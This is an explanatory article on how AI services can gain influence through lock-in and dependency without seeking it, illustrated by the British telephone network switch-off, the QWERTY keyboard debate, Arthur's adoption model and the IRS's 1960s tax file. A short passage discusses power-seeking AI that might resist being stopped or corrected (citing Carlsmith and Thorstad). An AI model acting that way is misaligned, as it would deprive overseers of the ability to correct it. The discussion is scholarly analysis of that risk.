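# Lock-in and dependency: how widely used AI services gain influence without seeking it

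## What it means for a service to gain influence without seeking it

Lock-in occurs when leaving a technology or its supplier takes more money or effort than staying, even when something better exists. Economists have studied it since the 1980s in markets ranging from telephones and operating systems to razor blades. It now matters for artificial intelligence because firms, public bodies and individuals are arranging their work around AI systems supplied by a small number of companies. Such a system affects what many people do and can be very hard to remove, even if it isn't trying to stay in place.

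Britain's old telephone network is an example of a service gaining influence without seeking it. The Public Switched Telephone Network, which carries analogue calls over copper wire, has no aims. The telecommunications industry announced in November 2017 that it would retire the network. Manufacturers have stopped making spare parts, engineers make repairs with pieces from sections already out of service, and the network had more than 2,600 major incidents in 2024/25, according to the British government's guidance page *Moving landlines to digital technologies* (2025). The network was still running in late 2026. The industry had moved the closing date from 2025 to 31 January 2027, and about a million lines had yet to switch at the end of October, as Jackson (2026) reported in *Openreach warn 1 million analogue UK phone lines yet to make digital*.

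The obstacle was the equipment other people had connected to the wires. Shops had connected payment terminals, and building owners had connected lift telephones, fire alarm panels and door entry systems. Elderly and disabled people also relied on the lines for telecare, the pendants and base units they use to call for help at home. About 1.8 million households use telecare, according to Which?'s *Telecare and the PSTN switch-off*, an explainer from the British consumer organisation. Jackson attributes the delay mainly to these users, whose alarms did not always work on digital lines and whose suppliers were slow to adapt.

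The companies that ran the network wanted to get rid of it but for years could not. Can an AI service become as hard to remove? If so, who gains influence as a result, and does that influence count as power?

### Lock-in and dependency

An AI service is an AI system that performs tasks on request for users or other software, whether or not it has aims of its own. Examples include a chatbot that drafts letters and a model that a hospital's software uses to summarise patient notes. The provider is the company that supplies the service and can change, reprice or withdraw it.

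Switching costs keep a customer with one provider. They include everything the customer must spend or lose to move, including money, time, retraining, data and any new approval from a regulator or security office. The Oxford economist Klemperer (2005) explained in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* that such costs arise whenever a buyer makes an investment specific to the current seller that the buyer would have to repeat for a new one. Suppose a firm pays £100,000 a year for an AI service and a rival offers an equally good one for £90,000. If rewriting software and retraining staff would cost £50,000, the firm would need five years to recover that from the £10,000 annual saving. A firm that plans only three years ahead will stay. Over those three years, its provider could charge up to about £16,700 a year more than the rival before the firm gained anything by leaving.

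Lock-in affects more than price. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) adds a switching cost to a formal model of the AI market and finds that it weakens the customer's recourse. A customer who discovers a fault in the system may be unable to credibly threaten to leave, so the vendor has less reason to fix it.

Network effects tie people to a product by making it more valuable to each user as more people use it or build on it. Telephones have a direct network effect, since every new subscriber is someone else to call. Computers have an indirect one, since more owners of a machine lead to more programs written for it. The network effects of AI services are probably mostly indirect. A chatbot doesn't give better answers because a neighbour uses it too, but a popular model attracts add-on software and job applicants who already know how to use it.

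Dependency is reliance on a service such that losing it would do serious harm, whether or not a substitute exists. Dependency and lock-in can each exist without the other. A hospital depends on electricity because patients could die without it, but the hospital can change suppliers. A traveller with years of frequent-flyer points is locked in to an airline because leaving would mean giving up the points, but would come to no serious harm if the airline vanished.

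Dependence on a service can make its sudden loss far more costly than its everyday benefit would suggest, as with satellite navigation and timing. London Economics' *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (2021) put the benefit to the British economy at £13.62 billion a year and the cost of a 24-hour outage at £1.42 billion. The benefit averages about £37 million a day, so a one-day outage would cost nearly forty times as much as a normal day's use brings in. This is probably because the emergency services, shipping and finance have arranged their work around the signal and could not return to older methods overnight.

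### Influence, power and power-seeking

Influence, in ordinary speech, covers any effect on what other people do. A spelling checker influences how millions of people write, and hardly anyone would call it powerful. De facto power is narrower: the practical ability to shape other people's choices, held without formal authority. Here it arises from their reliance, a link for which the American sociologist Richard Emerson gave a simple formula. Power "resides implicitly in the other's dependency", Emerson (1962) wrote in *Power-Dependence Relations*, or in symbols:

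$$P_{AB} = D_{BA}$$

A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence grows with how much B wants what A can supply, and shrinks as B finds it easier to get the same thing elsewhere. Emerson defined power as the amount of resistance from B that A could potentially overcome, so A may have power for years without using it.

Dependence usually runs both ways. A company with a hundred million subscribers barely needs any one of them, but a supplier that earns a third of its income from one ministry has good reason to listen to that ministry. Emerson called the difference in power between the two sides the "power advantage" and derived four ways to reduce it. A customer of an AI provider can come to want the service less, develop other sources, make itself more valuable to the provider, or band together with other customers so that the provider cannot simply turn to them instead.

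Emerson's A and B are persons or groups, and A's power shows only when A demands something that B would rather not do. An AI service without aims makes no demands of its own. It influences people through the advice it gives and the wording it suggests, but the power that comes from their reliance on it belongs to whoever can change the terms, normally the provider. Sometimes nobody is well placed to exploit the reliance. The telephone companies, for example, wanted to close their network and could not do so on the date they had chosen. Emerson thought it might even make sense, in some relations, to speak of "the parties being controlled by the relation itself", and that seems a fair description of the telephone case.

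Power-seeking, by contrast, means acting to gain or keep resources and control because they help to reach a goal. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contrasts it with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and contain but does not try to avoid the clean-up. Carlsmith argues that systems that do not seek power may do a lot of harm but will not try to keep their power when people move to stop them. He therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it threatened humanity as a whole. He may well be right about harm on that scale, but for smaller harms, the telephone network suggests that a machine's lack of resistance is only modestly reassuring, because the delay there came from the needs of the people connected to it.

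Writers disagree about whether AI agents will seek power. Many argue that they will, because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that this does not follow, because money would help with many of his own goals and he still would not rob a bank. Whichever side is right, a service can gain influence because people rely on it, without pursuing anything.

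AI safety researchers care about this because some of them have proposed building advanced AI as a set of services. They reason that a service can do its tasks without seeking power. Eric Drexler's *Reframing superintelligence* (2019) makes such a proposal. But if reliance alone can produce power, these services may still gain some without seeking it.

### Three levels of lock-in

A hospital that can change its electricity supplier still cannot do without electricity. Similarly, leaving an AI supplier is different from leaving the technology, and there is one further level below these two.

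Lock-in to one model arises when people have fitted their instructions, tests and habits to a particular version, so switching even to a better version from the same company takes work. Lock-in to one provider arises when a customer has adapted its data, workflows, security processes and staff skills to one company's products. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how this lock-in gets stronger when the same company also supplies the cloud computing, office software and operating system. Lock-in to AI as a way of working means that going back to doing a task without AI is harder than continuing to use it, whichever company supplies it. One cause is deskilling, in which people lose an ability because a machine now does the task for them.

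Evidence for this last level is thin so far, though METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, found some by accident. Its earlier experiment, on data from February to June 2025, had found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. In August 2025 METR began a new experiment with more developers and newer tools, and significantly more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR considers the resulting productivity figures unreliable because of these refusals. The refusals show a strong preference for working with AI, but not that anyone had lost the ability to program without it.

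A firm can end its dependence at one level and remain dependent at another. If it moves from an old model to a newer one by the same company, it is as tied to that company as before. If it changes company, it may still rely on the same cloud provider or chip maker, since competing models can share these, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* points out. Using several competing providers at once, known as multi-homing, protects a firm well against dependence on any one of them but not against a general need for AI.

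Two papers on software differ over how worrying this is. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) considers firms that use AI to write their own programs instead of renting finished ones. These firms no longer depend on the software vendor, but they come to rely on companies that supply models, computing and development tools. The paper considers this change worthwhile because several companies offer comparable models and the firm can take its code elsewhere. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) is more concerned. It argues that as an organisation adapts its skills and processes to AI, its dependency shifts from the systems it uses to the conditions under which it can produce any system at all. The papers can both be right, since the first is about changing providers and the second describes a broader dependency. Being able to switch providers easily may even deepen reliance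 on AI in general, because a firm that can always find another model has little reason to maintain its ability to work without one.

### Three senses of "without seeking it"

To say that a service gained influence without seeking it may mean that the AI was not trying to gain influence, that the provider was not, or that nobody planned the result. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

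The claim about the AI's goals is the hardest to check. Carlsmith says he does not assume that anyone could easily tell whether a system is planning in pursuit of objectives. Treating an AI system as a service sets this question aside.

A provider's intentions are easier to identify than its software's, and many providers do want lock-in. *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, by Farrell and Klemperer, describes firms that compete for customers with introductory offers and price wars because customers who cannot easily leave will be profitable later. A company may sell a printer below cost and charge heavily for the ink. Some firms also create the incompatibility themselves. In Klemperer's example, Gillette repeatedly redesigned its razors so that other manufacturers' blades would not fit. When an AI company behaves this way, it is seeking influence, even though its software is not.

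A chatbot that remembers its user provides a better service, but anyone who leaves must teach a new system everything from the beginning. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that this burden becomes psychological as well as practical when the memory holds intimate disclosures, and proposes that a right to transfer the history to another provider would reduce it. This argument is theoretical and still needs to be tested by measurement. A company that built such a memory purely to please its users could end up with the same hold over them as one that built it to keep them from leaving.

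Lock-in can also happen without anyone planning it. When each adopter's choice affects the next one's, early events, "whether accidental or strategic", determine much of what follows, as Klemperer puts it in a summary that draws on the economist Brian Arthur's model of competing technologies. A shopkeeper who put a payment terminal on a telephone line made a sensible decision about one shop. Together, a great many such decisions made the network difficult to close, though nobody had chosen that outcome.

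### Four questions to put to a case

Four questions help to tell these possibilities apart when a real service proves hard to remove:

1. What had people built around the service?
2. Who wanted that?
3. What did removal cost in time, money and quality?
4. Who gained leverage?

Alarms, lifts, terminals and telecare depend on the telephone network, as do some circuits their owners had no record of. According to Jackson, large organisations with several suppliers and undocumented lines are among the hardest to move. The makers of alarms and terminals wanted a dependable line that was already in the building, but it is hard to find anyone who wanted a network that could not be shut down.

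Removal will have taken more than nine years from announcement to planned closure. The costs include replacement equipment, free engineer visits for vulnerable customers, and battery back-ups for telecare users who need them. Most people get clearer calls and better scam blocking, but those who have not moved in time get a temporary service with fewer features.

Customers had leverage at first. The industry delayed closing the old lines because hundreds of thousands of people depended on alarms that worked only on them. As the closing date approached, the companies regained leverage. Openreach, the BT-owned company that runs most of the lines, now says there will be no further delay, and customers who remain on the old lines will eventually be moved to the temporary service, which costs more.

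## The typewriter keyboard and the theory of path dependence

Nobody can set a date for retiring the QWERTY keyboard layout, as the British telephone companies could for their network, because the layout has no owner. Typists have used QWERTY, named after the first six letters of its top row, for about 150 years. Since the 1980s economists have argued over whether it lasted because it was good enough or because people were stuck with it, and that argument shaped much of the theory of path dependence. According to the theory, early and sometimes accidental choices can determine which outcomes remain possible later, even when everyone acts sensibly.

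### How QWERTY took over

The economic historian Paul David started the dispute with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), which begins with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. In Sholes's machine, metal bars swung up and struck the paper from below, where the typist could not see the result. Bars that followed each other quickly tended to clash and jam, and a stuck bar made the machine print the same letter repeatedly until the typist lifted the carriage to look. Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to make the clashes rarer. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics made the last changes, including moving the R into the top row, which then held every letter a salesman needed to type the brand name, TYPE WRITER.

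The layout's early lead was tiny. The machine cost $125 and went on sale during a depression, and David estimates that the United States had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Rival designs soon avoided the jamming problem, for example by putting the type on a revolving sleeve. Two successful makes, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, came with an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these rival designs began offering QWERTY as an option, so the layout was becoming standard even as the engineering reason for it disappeared.

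David's explanation starts with touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s. Its first practitioners adapted it to Remington's keyboard. Touch typing made the typewriter part of a larger system of machines, typists, employers and typing schools, and he argues that three features of that system together produced lock-in.

Technical interrelatedness means that the parts of a system are useful only if they fit each other. An office got little from a typewriter unless it could hire someone who knew the keys by heart, and a typist's training was of little use without matching machines. Each office that bought a QWERTY machine improved the job prospects of everyone who had learned QWERTY, even though the office only wanted its letters typed.

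The system as a whole had economies of scale. The more typists knew QWERTY, the cheaper it was for an office to run QWERTY machines, and the more offices ran them, the more sense it made to learn QWERTY. David compares the process to drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and each ball drawn at random is put back with another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the share of red balls rises from a half to two thirds. The hundredth draw shifts the share by less than one percentage point, so early draws matter far more than late ones. In a version where the leading colour's advantage grows without limit, one colour's share is certain to approach 100%, but nobody can predict which.

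Quasi-irreversible investment is spending that people cannot get back if they change course. A typist could not sell or convert a memorised layout, whereas manufacturers could change the keys on a machine more and more cheaply. It was therefore profitable for manufacturers to fit their typewriters to the typists, who could not easily retrain. By this account, the lock-in lay in people's training, and it survived the change from typewriters to computers because people still had that training.

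August Dvorak, who patented a rival keyboard in the 1930s, suspected that the typewriter companies were conspiring to suppress it. David rejected conspiracy, blind custom and state control as explanations. He argued that buyers and makers were free to choose, but that they chose within a system that was "nobody's design".

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

As David pointed out, one industry's history cannot show how often chance decides such matters. The economist Brian Arthur instead studied the problem with a model simple enough to solve, which he first presented in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Scott Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, reports that the version published in 1989 has over 13,000 citations and credits it with showing that the market chooses the best technology only under certain conditions.

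Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People adopt one at a time, whenever their old equipment wears out. They cannot wait, and they keep what they choose. Half of them would prefer A if the two were equally widespread, and the other half would prefer B. To an observer who knows everything except the order in which people arrive, the sequence looks as random as a series of coin tosses.

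Each earlier adopter makes a technology more valuable to the next one, perhaps because experience has improved it. Let $g$ be the size of a person's preference for their favourite and $r$ the value that each earlier adopter adds. Write $n_A$ and $n_B$ for the number of people who have already chosen each technology. Somebody who prefers B gives it up for A only when the value added by A's extra adopters outweighs the preference:

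$$r\,n_A > g + r\,n_B \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n_A - n_B > \frac{g}{r}$$

Each person's choice depends only on their own preference and how far one technology leads the other. Someone who prefers B switches to A once A's lead passes a threshold, and someone who prefers A switches to B under the same condition. Below the threshold, each person takes their favourite, so the lead goes up or down by one at random. Above it, everyone takes the leader, and the other technology gains no more adopters.

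Suppose the preference gap is 2 and each earlier adopter adds 0.5 to a technology's value. The threshold is then a lead of 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 adopters. At a lead of exactly four, the trailing technology's supporters are indifferent between the two and can be assumed to still choose their favorite. At a lead of five, they choose the leading technology instead, and the market is locked in.

Lock-in takes 25 adoptions on average. Until then, each adoption changes a lead of $d$ to $d+1$ or $d-1$ with equal chance. The average of $(d+1)^2$ and $(d-1)^2$ is $d^2+1$, so the square of the lead grows by one per adoption on average. It starts at zero and reaches 25 at lock-in, when either technology leads by five. There is a one in sixteen chance that the first five people all prefer the same technology, in which case lock-in takes only five adoptions.

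In this symmetrical case neither outcome is better for the group. Suppose instead that the people who prefer B do so by only 1. They will choose A once it leads by three, while those who prefer A will choose B only once it leads by five. A then takes the market with probability 5/8, and the market settles on one option after 15 adoptions on average. Universal use of B is now the worse result, because those who prefer A lose more by it than those who prefer B gain. It still happens three times in eight, even though every adopter chose the option that was better for them at the time.

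Small incentives also stop working as the lead grows. With the original numbers, a subsidy just over 0.5 is enough to bring a B supporter back when A leads by five, but when A leads by 25 the subsidy must exceed 10.5. Arthur contrasts this with technologies whose value falls as more people adopt them, such as hydroelectric power, where builders use up the best dam sites first. In those cases the leading technology becomes less attractive, and the market settles into a predictable split.

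The result depends on new adopters continuing to add value. If they stop before either technology has pulled far enough ahead, both can survive, as Arthur acknowledges. An AI provider's millionth customer may add much less to the service than its thousandth did, which would weaken Arthur's mechanism.

### Switching costs and the price of staying

Nobody sets a price in Arthur's model, and what holds people in place is other people's choices. Switching costs would hold a customer even if nobody else used the product. The earlier example of a firm that stays with a dearer AI service follows a general rule: a customer who plans $T$ years ahead, pays $p$ a year and could pay a rival $q$ should leave when

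$$T\,(p-q) > C$$

where $C$ is the cost of switching, so the provider can charge up to $C/T$ a year more than the rival. Switching costs and the pull of other people's choices may act at once. Railway companies nearly always built new lines to the gauge of their neighbours' track, as the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* recounts, even where engineers favoured another width. A company that later wanted to change would have had to pay for the conversion and would also have lost its through traffic unless its neighbours converted too.

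Switching costs encourage providers to attract customers with low introductory prices and charge them more later. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* calls this pattern "invest then harvest" and credits the economists Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro with describing it in 1988. Suppose that serving a customer costs £60 a year, that customers stay two years and that leaving after the first would cost them £30. In the second year a rival offers the service at cost, £60, so the current provider can charge £90 and make £30. Providers know this beforehand, so competition for new customers pushes the first-year price down to £30. The customer pays £120 over the two years, which is what the service cost to supply.

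Lock-in has not cost this customer anything, because competition made the provider give back its later profit through an early discount. The customer does lose money if they build more on the service than either side expected. If leaving costs £50 by the second year, the provider can charge £110, which brings the total bill to £140, and no early discount offsets the extra £20. This seems likely with AI services, because buyers often do not know at the start how much they will later build on them, although customers' moves between models in 2026 are also evidence about how much switching costs.

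### The evidence for the Dvorak keyboard

David argued that QWERTY was slower than Dvorak's keyboard. According to him, US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard would pay for itself within ten days of their return to full-time work. He also cited Apple's advertising claim that it let people type 20–40% faster.

The American economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis concluded in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior, and that it was "about as good a design as any alternative". Their summary for a general audience, *Typing Errors* (1996) in Reason magazine, covers the main trials. The last trial below is a later one by Leonard West, a researcher in vocational education.

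| Trial | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 14 typists retrained on Dvorak; 18 retrained on QWERTY | Dvorak group 75% faster after 83 hours; QWERTY group 28% faster |
| General Services Administration, mid-1950s | 10 typists retrained on Dvorak; 10 matched QWERTY typists | Over 100 hours to regain the old speed; QWERTY group then improved more with practice |
| Western Electric, 1973 | 6 typists retrained on Dvorak | 2.6% faster than on QWERTY after 104 hours |
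| Oregon State University, 1978 | Typists retrained on Dvorak | Up to 97.6% of their old speed after 100 hours |
| West, 1998 | 8 QWERTY typists using both keyboards | Dvorak 4.0% faster on common pairs of letters |

The Navy trial is by far the most favourable to Dvorak, but it has serious flaws. The two groups were not comparable. The Dvorak typists typed far more slowly than their measured dexterity would suggest, so they had plenty of room to improve, and the report gives no dexterity scores for the QWERTY group. The experimenters also compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, but averaged the QWERTY group's first four and last four because three of its typists had started with a net score of zero. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that the averaging at the start alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Earle Strong, the Pennsylvania State University professor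 who later conducted the General Services Administration trial, reported that Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who held the keyboard's patent, was in charge of the Navy trial.

Other favourable reports have similar problems. Time magazine reported a claim by the University of Chicago's demonstration school that children learned to type twice as fast on Dvorak's layout. According to the Reason article, Dvorak's own studies compared pupils at that university's school with pupils in ordinary high schools, and the two groups differed in age, ability and hours of teaching. In a 1953 trial for the Australian Post Office, the Dvorak layout showed no advantage until the experimenters adjusted the procedure to "remove psychological impediments".

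Strong's trial was better designed, since he matched the groups and gave both extra practice. But it still measured retraining, and people who have typed on one layout for years carry its habits over to another. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, concluded that none of the earlier research on either side had isolated the effect of the keyboards. To avoid this problem, West timed the same people on both layouts, but there were only eight of them and they typed pairs of letters, not running text. The Santa Fe Institute, where Arthur worked, published the paper as support for the view that path dependence can lead to inefficiency.

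If Dvorak's layout is about 4% faster and takes about 100 hours to learn, a typist who produces nothing during the training needs some 2,500 hours of typing to make up the lost time. That is more than a year for somebody who types all day and nearly seven years for somebody who types an hour a day, far longer than ten days. On these figures few experienced QWERTY users would gain much by changing, though a full-time typist with a long career ahead would gain a little. This fits David's third cause rather well, since a person who has never typed would do slightly better to learn Dvorak, while experienced typists stay with QWERTY because of the time they have already spent learning it.

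A ten-day payback also makes David's account harder to accept. He explained employers' reluctance to pay for retraining by noting that typists could take the skill to another job. But an employer who recovered the cost that quickly would have had little to fear from a typist who left after a year. Liebowitz and Margolis ask why firms with large typing pools would have turned down an investment that repaid itself 23 times in one year. The most likely answer is that the return was not that high.

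They also dispute the history. In the popular version, QWERTY won because Frank McGurrin, supposedly the world's only touch typist, happened to use a Remington when he won a contest in Cincinnati in July 1888. But newspapers of the time reported many contests, with machines of several makes. In February 1889, *The New York Times* described a demonstration in Brooklyn at which Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. QWERTY prevailed over real competitors, which weakens the idea that a single accident decided the outcome. This does not show that the best layout won, because the early makers competed on whole machines, not just keyboards.

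A laboratory experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan also supports Liebowitz and Margolis's position. In sixty rounds of competition between platforms, the participants never became stuck on the inferior one, even when it had a large head start. In *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect* (2009), the economist Peter Klein took this as a reason to doubt that QWERTY effects have any economic significance. The experiment is evidence that people can coordinate on a better network, but it is weaker evidence about what happens once they have trained for the worse one, because its participants had no long-standing habits to give up.

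### Three degrees of path dependence

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis divide path dependence into three degrees to determine whether QWERTY's survival would be a failure if Dvorak's layout really were a little better.

- **First degree.** An early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone who parts their hair on the left one morning may do so for life, and no other parting would have been better.
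- **Second degree.** The choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that when they made it. People may regret the result, but it was not an error given what they knew.
- **Third degree.** A better outcome was available, people knew or could have known of it, some feasible arrangement would have secured it, and they did not get it.

Only third-degree path dependence is a remediable error, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare because a known loss is also an opportunity for profit. If the gain from switching everyone to a better standard exceeded the cost, somebody could buy the rights to that standard, pay people to switch and keep part of the gain.

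Liebowitz and Margolis examine an example that Arthur used in 1989. The first adopter of technology A receives a payoff of 10 and the first adopter of B only 4, but B improves faster and overtakes A after thirty adoptions. Adopters who look only at today's payoff always choose A. Adopters who can see how the payoffs will change, and who will share in the later improvements, should all choose B from the start. So people settle on A only if someone knows that B is better, the adopters don't, and the person who knows fails to profit from it. Liebowitz and Margolis call these conditions very restrictive.

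Their main illustration is the history of video recorders. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977, RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format that could record for four hours, against two for the newest Betamax, and within months VHS was outselling it. An early lead is evidently not always enough to keep a market. In Arthur's terms, many buyers' preference for longer recording was large compared with the value of Betamax's lead.

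David (1999) replied in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* that the argument from profit is circular, because it treats the absence of a correction as proof that there was nothing to correct. He also argued that the burden of proof should fall on those who believe the market found the best outcome, since economic theory gives no reason to expect it where one person's adoption benefits others. And he thought it a mistake to judge a keyboard only on modern machines, since decades of extra effort on manual typewriters would count as a loss even if computers have now made the difference trivial.

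David's central reply concerns the cost of escape. *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (David, 2000) defines lock-in as a state, good or bad, that a system will not leave without an outside shock. Liebowitz and Margolis's definition of third-degree path dependence counts an error only if people would gain by leaving after paying all the costs of doing so. David doubts that rational people would remain in such a state for long, so the definition leaves the category almost empty. Suppose a standard is worth £100 million less than its alternative. If changing it costs £120 million, Liebowitz and Margolis see no remediable error, because staying is cheaper. David would point out that people are still £100 million worse off than they might have been. If changing costs £80 million and everyone does change, the market has corrected itself, but the £80 million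 is still a cost of the earlier choice.

The two sides mostly ask about different moments. Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether people should switch keyboards now, and they are probably right that most should not. David asks whether a different start would have left people better off and whether anyone could have foreseen that. Anyone deciding how much to build around a new service faces David's question, because leaving is still easy at that point.

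Arthur's theory depends on the keyboard even less than David's does. His first example was an island where drivers can choose either side of the road. One side will prevail, though neither has to be worse than the other. Arthur did believe QWERTY was inefficient, and the Santa Fe Institute's note on West's paper records how much the example had influenced him. But the lead of five follows from the model's assumptions and would hold even if every Dvorak trial were worthless. The best support for the theory now comes from markets for networked technology, where, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, it has been standard since the 1990s.

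### Where intent comes in

In David's account, nobody has to aim for lock-in. Sholes wanted fewer jams, Remington wanted sales, and typists wanted jobs. David (1999) includes this in the definition of a path-dependent outcome, which must result from people's interactions without their choosing it collectively. If one powerful actor did make the decisive choice, that actor must have given little weight to the consequences that later mattered. An AI provider could meet that condition by releasing a popular model to gain customers without much thought for what hospitals or ministries would build on it.

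Adopters in Arthur's model choose deliberately for themselves but don't consider the market's future. He also explicitly assumes that nobody owns the technologies or can manipulate their prices. Without that assumption, a company can buy lock-in. In the earlier worked example, with a preference gap of 2 and a gain of 0.5 per adopter, an owner of A can win the first five customers, whatever they prefer, by offering a discount of just over 2 to the first, just over 1.5 to the second, and so on down to almost nothing for the fifth. These discounts total little more than 5 and lock the market, which would have taken 25 adoptions on average by chance. By the time A leads by 25, even people who prefer B value A at 10.5 more than B, and the owner can charge nearly that much extra.

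Liebowitz and Margolis would reply that B's owner can offer discounts too, and that the owner of the better technology can afford larger ones. This argument is sound when both owners have money and foresight. Dvorak owned the patent on his layout, but he was a professor competing with an established industry.

A customer's investment in a service may create switching costs that nobody intended, but the provider chooses both the introductory discount and the later price rise.

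Some firms have applied the theory. The Santa Fe Institute's page quotes Eric Schmidt, who was chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems when it released the programming language Java, as saying, "We launched Java based on Arthur's ideas." An early lead in a technology market is therefore weak evidence that the lead arose by accident, since a company that knows the theory may have spent money to get it.

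## Tax software from the 1960s that the US government still cannot retire

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps the accounts of individual taxpayers in the Individual Master File, which dates from the 1960s. The agency has been trying to replace it since the late 1990s. Unlike QWERTY and Betamax, the file has never had a rival, and because the IRS runs it for its own use, no company discounted it to win customers. It is therefore an example of lock-in through integration alone, in which other systems and people's daily work have come to rely on one piece of software.

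### What the file does and what depends on it

The file's software processes transactions in batches each night. According to the IRS's account of how the file handles personal data, the software prepares incoming returns in a "pre-posting" phase, posts them to taxpayers' accounts and analyses the results. It then produces data for refunds and notices, reports, and data feeds for other bodies. Programmers wrote it in COBOL, a business programming language from about 1960, and in assembly language, where they write a particular type of computer's instructions almost one by one.

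The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Information Technology* (2025) that virtually all the IRS's applications and processes depend directly or indirectly on the file's output. According to the IRS's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan*, more than 60,000 employees also work each day in a case system that draws on the agency's master files and posts updates back to them. There is little sign that anyone wanted the agency to rely this much on one file. Each new program needed taxpayer data, and the file was the authoritative place to get it.

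The IRS collects about 95% of the money that funds federal programmes, so a serious failure would affect far more than the agency. Even ordinary delays are expensive, because the IRS owes interest on late refunds. FedScoop reported that the IRS paid individuals more than $2.6 billion in interest in the first 11 months of 2025, and processing delays account for part of that.

### The attempts to replace it

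The first attempt in the current modernisation programme was the Customer Account Data Engine, or CADE. The IRS initially expected it to cost $66 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The IRS Technology Modernization Program* (2024), but abandoned it after repeated delays and cost overruns. Its successor, CADE 2, started in 2009. From then until September 2024, the IRS spent $2 billion on modernising the file, about thirty times the first estimate for CADE, although the two projects differ in design and prices rose in between.

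The Congressional Research Service and GAO record what became of the main deadlines:

| Goal | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CADE ready to use | Late 2001 | The IRS stopped work in 2009 |
| Second phase of CADE 2 | January 2014 | The IRS moved the date to 2023 |
| Full replacement of the file | 2030 | The date became unknown after the IRS suspended two essential projects in 2022 |
| Retirement of the file | Fiscal year 2028 | The IRS paused its modernisation programmes in March 2025 |

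In 2016 the IRS began the Individual Tax Processing Engine, a project to rewrite the file's two most complex programs in Java, a modern language. These programs post transactions and settle and analyse accounts. The engine was due in January 2025 and went into production in mid-2025.

Reuters' *US IRS pauses modernization investments to evaluate AI technology* (2025) reported that the March 2025 pause was meant to give the IRS time to rethink its plans in light of new AI tools. IRS leaders hoped that generative AI could translate the old code. By June the agency had drafted nine initiatives to replace its 23 modernisation programmes, but work on the file continued. According to the IRS plan, programmers have converted six of the pre-posting runs to Java and intend to finish more in 2026 and 2027 before starting on the runs that finalise accounts. The plan's objectives for those two years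 do not include switching the file off. The money left from the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 law that paid for much of this work, will run out in fiscal 2028 (Government Executive, 2026), the year the file was supposed to be retired.

### Why the replacement has to copy the original

The new engine's outputs must match those of the programs it replaces. *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, describes how the IRS checked this. Testers compared the outputs of the old assembly code and the new Java code and investigated each mismatch. Some mismatches came from mistakes in the Java, and others from inconsistently formatted data in the old file that had never caused trouble before. The IRS let some differences stand, provided further tests showed no harm to downstream systems.

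Suppose the old program fills an empty date field with zeros, and a separate program that prints notices treats zeros as "no payment due". A new engine that left the field blank could cause thousands of people to get the wrong letter, even if it followed tax law correctly, because the notice program relied on a behavior of the old code that nobody had thought of as a requirement.

Some of the real rules may also exist in full only in the code. The IRS plan includes "logic extraction" from the old runs, which means studying the software to work out what it does. Few people can do this. According to the plan, new staff are increasingly unfamiliar with the old languages and data structures, and the employees who know them are eligible to retire. Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is evaluating its tech investments and modernization* (2025) reported that a senior IRS technology official told reporters the agency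 had begun moving away from the old languages a decade earlier because fewer people knew them. Waiting therefore makes the replacement harder, even if the old file keeps working perfectly.

The IRS also had to run both systems side by side before it could trust the new one. It planned to do so from April to December 2024, once the engine had completed 38 processing cycles without a defect. By September 2023 the project team knew it would not meet that condition. In November the chief information officer agreed to start the parallel run anyway and fix defects along the way.

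TIGTA lists the resulting risks. The engine would take over before it had been through a peak filing season and before its end-of-year cycles were fully tested. Both systems would need time on the same mainframes. The engine had at first taken 4.6 hours to run a job with a three-hour limit, and it met the limit only after the team doubled the engine's share of the machine. Programmers would also have to maintain the old file throughout so that the IRS could return to it if the engine failed.

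The IRS chose to wait until after the 2025 filing season. It had estimated that a six-month delay could cost up to $70 million, about a fifth of what it had planned to spend on modernising the file in fiscal 2024. A small slip can cost this much because a team that misses January has to wait until the spring rush is over. Danny Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, wanted a successful period on the modern version before retiring the old one, according to Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* (2024).

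### How much of the delay is lock-in

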